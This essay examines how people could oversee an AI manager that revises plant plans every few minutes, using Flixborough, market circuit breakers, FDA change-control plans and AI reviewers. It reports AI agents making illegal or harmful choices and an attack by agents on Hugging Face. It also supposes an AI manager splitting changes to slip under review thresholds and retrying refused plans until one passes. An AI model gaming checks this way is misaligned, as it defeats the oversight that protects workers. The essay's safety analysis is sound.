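Anthropic doesn't report how often Cash changed its targets or rules, so it is unclear whether frequent revision caused any of the project's problems. The company does describe several problems that people noticed. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in January, both AIs were ready to agree. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, and stopped after a colleague objected. When an unverified vote led Claudius to announce that an employee was the new chief executive, the people running the project had to restore Cash to the position.

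In each case a person noticed the mistake, often someone who happened to be reading the conversation. This worked during office hours, when the building was full of curious AI specialists, but less well at night. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting about "eternal transcendence" for hours. According to one message, such an exchange had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. An AI manager revising a plan every ten minutes would have issued 76 plans in that time.

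Planned checks were more dependable. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before every purchase, and a bad decision couldn't immediately cost the shop money. Anthropic also made it look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Anthropic calls this one of its most effective changes. But the shop also got better models, instructions and tools during the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

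The shop's mistakes were easy to trace to the AI because everyone knew it ran the shop. Tracing can take much longer when the effects appear in another organisation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not identify them as the likely source until 20 July. These dates show how long OpenAI took to trace the attack, not how long Hugging Face took to notice it. The agents weren't managers, but a similar delay would be a serious problem for a company whose AI manager had issued a harmful plan. In the seven days from the end of the attack to 20 July, a manager that revised its plan every ten minutes would have produced 1,008 newer versions. Investigators would need a record of which version each crew was following at the time to find the harmful one.

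## The record of rules that delay a change until it is examined

An AI manager that revises a plan every ten minutes leaves people no time to examine one version before the next arrives. Some industries accept a delay so that someone can examine each change before it takes effect. A good examination may be useful because it brings in people who know things the author doesn't, puts the author's assumptions in writing, lets others object, and makes a named person answerable for the decision, rather than because of the delay itself. A faster process could keep some of these benefits but not all.

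### A bypass pipe built in two days

In 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough, England, made a raw material for nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure through a row of six reactors. On the evening of 27 March, staff found a leak in reactor 5. The next morning they traced it to a crack about six feet long, and the managers decided to remove the reactor, join reactors 4 and 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart the plant. Workers finished the pipe by the following evening, and the plant ran with it for two months. On 1 June, during another start-up, the pipe gave way and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people.

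The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry, describes how little design work went into the pipe. Staff calculated that it was wide enough for the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind would hold the pressure. But the bypass had flexible bellows at both ends and needed two bends, because each reactor stood lower than the one before. Nobody at the managers' meeting had noticed the difference in height.

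The pressure pushed on each end of the pipe with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the ends were at different heights, the two pushes were out of line and tended to turn the pipe. The bellows had to resist with a sideways force of

F = PA·e/L,

where PA is the push on each end, 2e is the distance between the lines of the two pushes, and 2L is the distance between the centres of the bellows. This came to about 2.8 tonnes, on parts that are not designed to take any sideways force. The bellows manufacturer's guide warned against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor.

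Engineers in 1974 did not know enough to reliably estimate the pressure at which such a pipe would become unstable, so a reviewer could not have predicted the accident. The reviewer could still have rejected the design because it broke the manufacturer's instructions.

The inquiry blamed haste for part of this. If the managers had first inspected the other reactors, the plant would have stayed shut for several days and the work on the pipe would not have been rushed. The inquiry believed, but was not certain, that the staff would then have recognised at least some of the problems.

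But time alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The pipe was in use for two months without anyone discovering what was wrong with it. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not replaced him. None of the senior staff, who were chemical engineers, could recognise what the inquiry called a simple engineering problem. They could have consulted a better-qualified engineer at an associated company, but did not. He later testified that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before a restart.

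Software with access to the manufacturer's guide could have rejected the Flixborough pipe design in seconds, but only if someone had entered the pipe's two bends and two sets of bellows. A fast review therefore depends on a good record of the proposed change, and the people at Flixborough had only a chalk drawing on a floor, which software could not have checked.

The inquiry also recommended running plants so that managers face as few critical decisions as possible in any given period, with little personal strain and few conflicting priorities. An AI manager doesn't get tired, but one that reconsidered a shutdown every ten minutes would put its human supervisors in the position this recommendation was meant to prevent.

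### What an American plant must settle before a change

Engineers now call the missing procedure "management of change", a concept that was not widely appreciated in 1974, according to Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made it compulsory for plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals in OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The requirement is paragraph (l) of the regulation 29 CFR 1910.119, which appears in the government's online code as the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address:

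- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- any changes it makes necessary in operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the workers affected by a change before the changed part of the process starts up. The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same design specification as the old one. Because the rule lists questions the employer must answer rather than prescribing designs, it avoids much of the lag that Rasmussen saw in detailed regulations.

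The rule sets no minimum waiting time, so the delay lasts only as long as it takes to answer the questions and train the workers. An AI manager might answer the questions in a second, but it can't train the workers that fast. If a crew needs half an hour to learn a new way of isolating a pump, the manager can't safely change that procedure every ten minutes.

Paragraph (l) also does not require each change to be examined by the kind of team that another part of the regulation requires for a plant's main hazard analysis. That team must have expertise in engineering and operations and include someone with experience of that particular process. Under paragraph (l), a company with no mechanical engineer could have written down the two Flixborough calculations as its technical basis and gone ahead with the change.

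It is harder to say which of an AI manager's decisions would count as changes. A new operating procedure clearly would. Moving technicians between units might, because a 2009 OSHA memorandum explains when organisational changes need the same analysis. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions as examples of changes that can affect safety. Reviewing every hourly reallocation would mean 24 reviews a day, but if none were reviewed, the manager could remove a unit's inspectors a few at a time without anyone examining the total.

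The managers at Flixborough regarded the bypass as temporary, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2004) drew the lesson that temporary changes need the same rigorous review as permanent ones. This lesson applies to every plan from a fast AI manager, because all of them are temporary, though a company might be tempted to exempt those that last only ten minutes.

Of the four benefits of an examination, the written record is the easiest to keep at high speed. Software can log the reason for every revision and the readings behind it, probably more completely than people would. A named person can also formally approve all 144 plans a day, but without reading them, that person is accountable only in name. The crew's knowledge is harder to include. A fitter may know that a gauge sticks in cold weather, but this can affect the plan only if he has already reported it or has time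 to object.

Flixborough shows why plants need a rule that delays changes until they are examined, but not how many accidents the rule has prevented. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar plants with and without it.

### Five seconds in the futures market

An exchange can impose a delay much faster than a chemical company can. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the flash crash. The E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell steeply. One large investor had begun to sell 75,000 of these contracts at 2:32 pm New York time, through a program with no limit on price or time. According to Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, the buy orders waiting in the market fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to about 1,000 some four minutes later.

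The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits this with starting the recovery. Separate testimony from CME Group gives the details:

| | E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| Before the pause | Price falls 12.75 points in about half a second |
| Gap between best buying and selling prices | Widens from 0.25 to 6.5 points |
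| Pause | 5 seconds, from about 2:45:28 pm |
| After the pause | Gap returns to 0.25, and the price rises by more than 40 points |

In their slides, the two regulators also say the rebound began with the pause (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The timing fits well, but this is a single event with no comparison case, so prices might have recovered without the pause. CME Group also has an interest in showing that its software worked.

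The five-second pause in trading probably helped by stopping sellers long enough for buyers to respond. It can't have been a deliberative check, because nobody can find out in five seconds why a market is collapsing. Berman, an SEC official, says the regulators' preliminary report, published 12 days later, contained no real explanation, and their final findings weren't published until the end of September. A short pause in an AI manager's revisions could similarly let crews catch up with the current plan, but nobody would have judged whether the plan was any good.

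Even this benefit depends on what caused the trouble. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought a five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short after major news.

The pause also covered only one market. While the E-Mini was recovering, hundreds of shares and funds fell to absurd prices, some to a penny or less. Many trading firms had their own pauses, which began at different times and under different conditions, so some firms withdrew while others kept selling. Traders told the SEC they didn't know whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent at one point but still had too few buyers, and a minute later they were down 36 per cent.

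In a plant, pausing only one department could cause similar trouble. If the AI manager stops revising the maintenance plan while another system keeps moving chemicals through the pipes, the crew's plan goes out of date. A useful pause would have to cover everyone whose work depends on the plan, or begin only once the process is in a state where waiting is safe.

### When people expect the halt

China introduced halts for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index that covers about 70 per cent of the market's value, moved 5 per cent from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 per cent, trading stopped for the rest of the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times on the two days when this happened:

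| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, 15-minute halt begins | 1:12 pm | 9:42 am |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 pm | 9:57 am |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:33 pm | 9:58 am |

The regulator suspended the scheme after four trading days. It admitted that the halts had amplified the swings they were meant to reduce, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

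One possible reason is the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before trading stops, and their sales then bring the halt on. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that volatility rises sharply as a market nears the threshold for a halt, which makes the market more likely to reach it. The paper reports that its analysis of market data supports the model.

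Jian and colleagues looked for the same effect second by second in China's index futures. As the index approached a threshold, prices were no more likely to fall and ordinary volatility changed little, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. Traders wanted to trade more, while the supply of offers from others did not change significantly. In a comparison period before the scheme began, a large fall in the index did not make jumps more likely in this way.

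This is fairly good evidence that the thresholds changed how people traded, but it comes from a scheme that lasted four days, after months of market turmoil. The finding is also disputed. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 per cent thresholds. But after trading resumed, the market traded between those thresholds for only about six minutes on the first day and one minute on the second, which is very little data for either conclusion. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility.

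The small gap between the thresholds probably mattered as well. After a 5 per cent fall, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. Halts were also much more frequent than in the United States, where the exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* records only one such halt there before 2020.

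Investors can also exploit a price limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors in China pushed shares up to the daily limit and sold them at a profit the next day.

An AI manager could respond to a delay rule in similar ways, though this is an inference from markets, and researchers have not observed it in a plant. Suppose the next day's schedule freezes at noon. If several AI managers share the same technicians, each has a reason to claim them at 11:59, before the others do. If only changes that move more than ten technicians need a review, a manager rewarded for speed might learn to move nine at a time. A manager with no competitors would have less reason to rush, but it could still learn to split its changes.

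The plant could reduce this problem by applying the threshold to the total change since the last full review instead of to each revision. Moving nine technicians twice would then trigger a review, just as moving 18 at once would. Managers could still rush to act before a deadline, so a plant with several managers would also need a rule for who gets the technicians.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

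American medical device regulation can examine changes without delaying every one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the company can sell the changed version. This is awkward for AI software that improves whenever its maker retrains it on new data. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

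The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The assessment should cover the changes both individually and together. The FDA also recommends that the list of changes be limited and specific enough to test.

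Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner if each new version finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a set of scans kept for testing. If a version fails, the company may not release it under the plan. The FDA examines the test and the range of changes, and the company then applies the test to each version.

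This means reviewers examine the limits on change instead of each change. They must decide whether every version that could pass the test would be safe, including versions that do not exist yet. That is harder than judging a single version, but they have to do it only once for each set of limits, and they can take months over it without slowing later changes.

For an AI manager, the equivalent would be a set of limits that people examine slowly and a program that checks every plan against them in seconds. The manager could revise its plans within the limits at any time but could not change the limits, so the plant would keep a slow upper level even though its plans changed quickly.

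The limits would have to cover small changes that add up. If each version of the stroke software could be one percentage point worse than the version before, the tenth update could be ten points worse than the original. Comparing every version with a fixed standard prevents this. Similarly, if the AI manager may move at most five technicians per revision and revises hourly, it can make 120 moves a day. A rule that each unit must always have at least four qualified inspectors is safer, however often the manager revises.

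They would also have to cover combinations. If each of 20 maintenance jobs can be done in the morning or the afternoon, there are 2²⁰ possible schedules, or more than a million. People can't examine them all, but they can examine the 190 pairs of jobs and list those that must never overlap, such as draining a pipe and working inside the tank it drains into. A program can then check any schedule against the list instantly. It would miss a hazard that arises only when three jobs overlap, unless someone had thought to look for it.

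An automatic check is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 bad plan in 100, and an AI manager slightly alters each refused plan and tries again. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 144 bad plans gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76 per cent. A plant should therefore count refusals and call in a person after a few of them, instead of letting the manager search for a version that passes.

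The comparison with medical devices is imperfect, however. The maker of stroke software can test it on thousands of old scans for which doctors know the right answer. A plant has no such collection for testing next week's maintenance plan, because the plan's safety depends on the current state of the pipes and on who is at work. The plant can check the plan against rules or in a simulation, but both contain assumptions that will go out of date, so the AI manager's limits need regular review too. The process safety rule requires plants to update their main hazard analysis at least every five years, but that minimum was designed for plants that people manage. An AI manager that tries unusual combinations might reach the edge of its limits much sooner.

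### AI reviewers that keep up with the manager

A company could also have a second AI system check each plan for dangers, including those that no written rule covers. This solves the timing problem. If new plans arrive at random, every ten minutes on average, and a review takes ten seconds, about 98 per cent of plans are still current when their review ends, compared with 5 per cent for a half-hour review. The AI reviewer can also read every plan in full and record its reasons.

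The software company that doubled its output used AI reviewers for most of its code changes without a visible fall in quality. But people still reviewed most of the changes too, so the results don't show what the AI reviewers could have done alone.

The main danger, already apparent in Anthropic's shop, is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the manager. Let p be the share of plans that are bad, s the share of those bad plans that result from an error the reviewer shares, and m the share of the rest that it misses. If the reviewer never catches a shared error, the share of all plans that are bad and still get approval is

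p·[s + (1 − s)·m].

Suppose 2 per cent of a manager's plans are bad, and the reviewer misses every error it shares with the manager and a tenth of the rest. If it shares none of the manager's errors, 0.2 per cent of plans are bad and pass review. If it shares half of them, the figure is 1.1 per cent. For a manager that issues 144 plans a day, that is about 1.6 bad plans a day instead of 0.3. Adding a second reviewer that shares the same errors reduces the 1.1 per cent only to 1.01 per cent, even if its other mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's.

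Research on language models suggests that s is well above zero. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but large and accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewer from another supplier therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem. The 60 per cent figure comes from test questions, not safety reviews, so it is not an estimate of s for a plant.

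Giving the reviewer different information may help more than using a different model. If the AI manager and the reviewer both read the same maintenance database, and the database wrongly lists a pipe as empty, both will probably approve work on the pipe. A reviewer that reads a separate pressure sensor could catch the mistake even if it runs on the same model as the manager. It could also request confirmation from the crew that the pipe is empty. Waiting for an answer would slow the review, but it would bring back some of the local knowledge that fast review leaves out.

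An AI reviewer can object to a plan, but it isn't at risk if the plan goes wrong. A fitter about to enter a tank has a much stronger reason to question the gas test. The plant could preserve his objection by letting any worker stop a job, even if the manager and reviewer have approved it. It would also need a named person accountable for the reviewer, with the authority to narrow the manager's limits or switch it off.

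That person would need to know how often the reviewer fails. One method is to add known faults to some plans, keep those plans from the crews, and count how many faults the reviewer catches. But the people who design the test will choose faults they can imagine, so they may miss a shared blind spot. The plant could instead have someone fully examine a random sample of approved plans. One person has time for 16 such reviews in a shift. If about 1.1 per cent of approved plans were bad and the person recognised every one, the sample would turn up a bad plan about once every six shifts. The crews would usually have finished the work by then, but the plant would learn that its AI reviewer was missing bad plans and could narrow the limits before the same error reached another crew.
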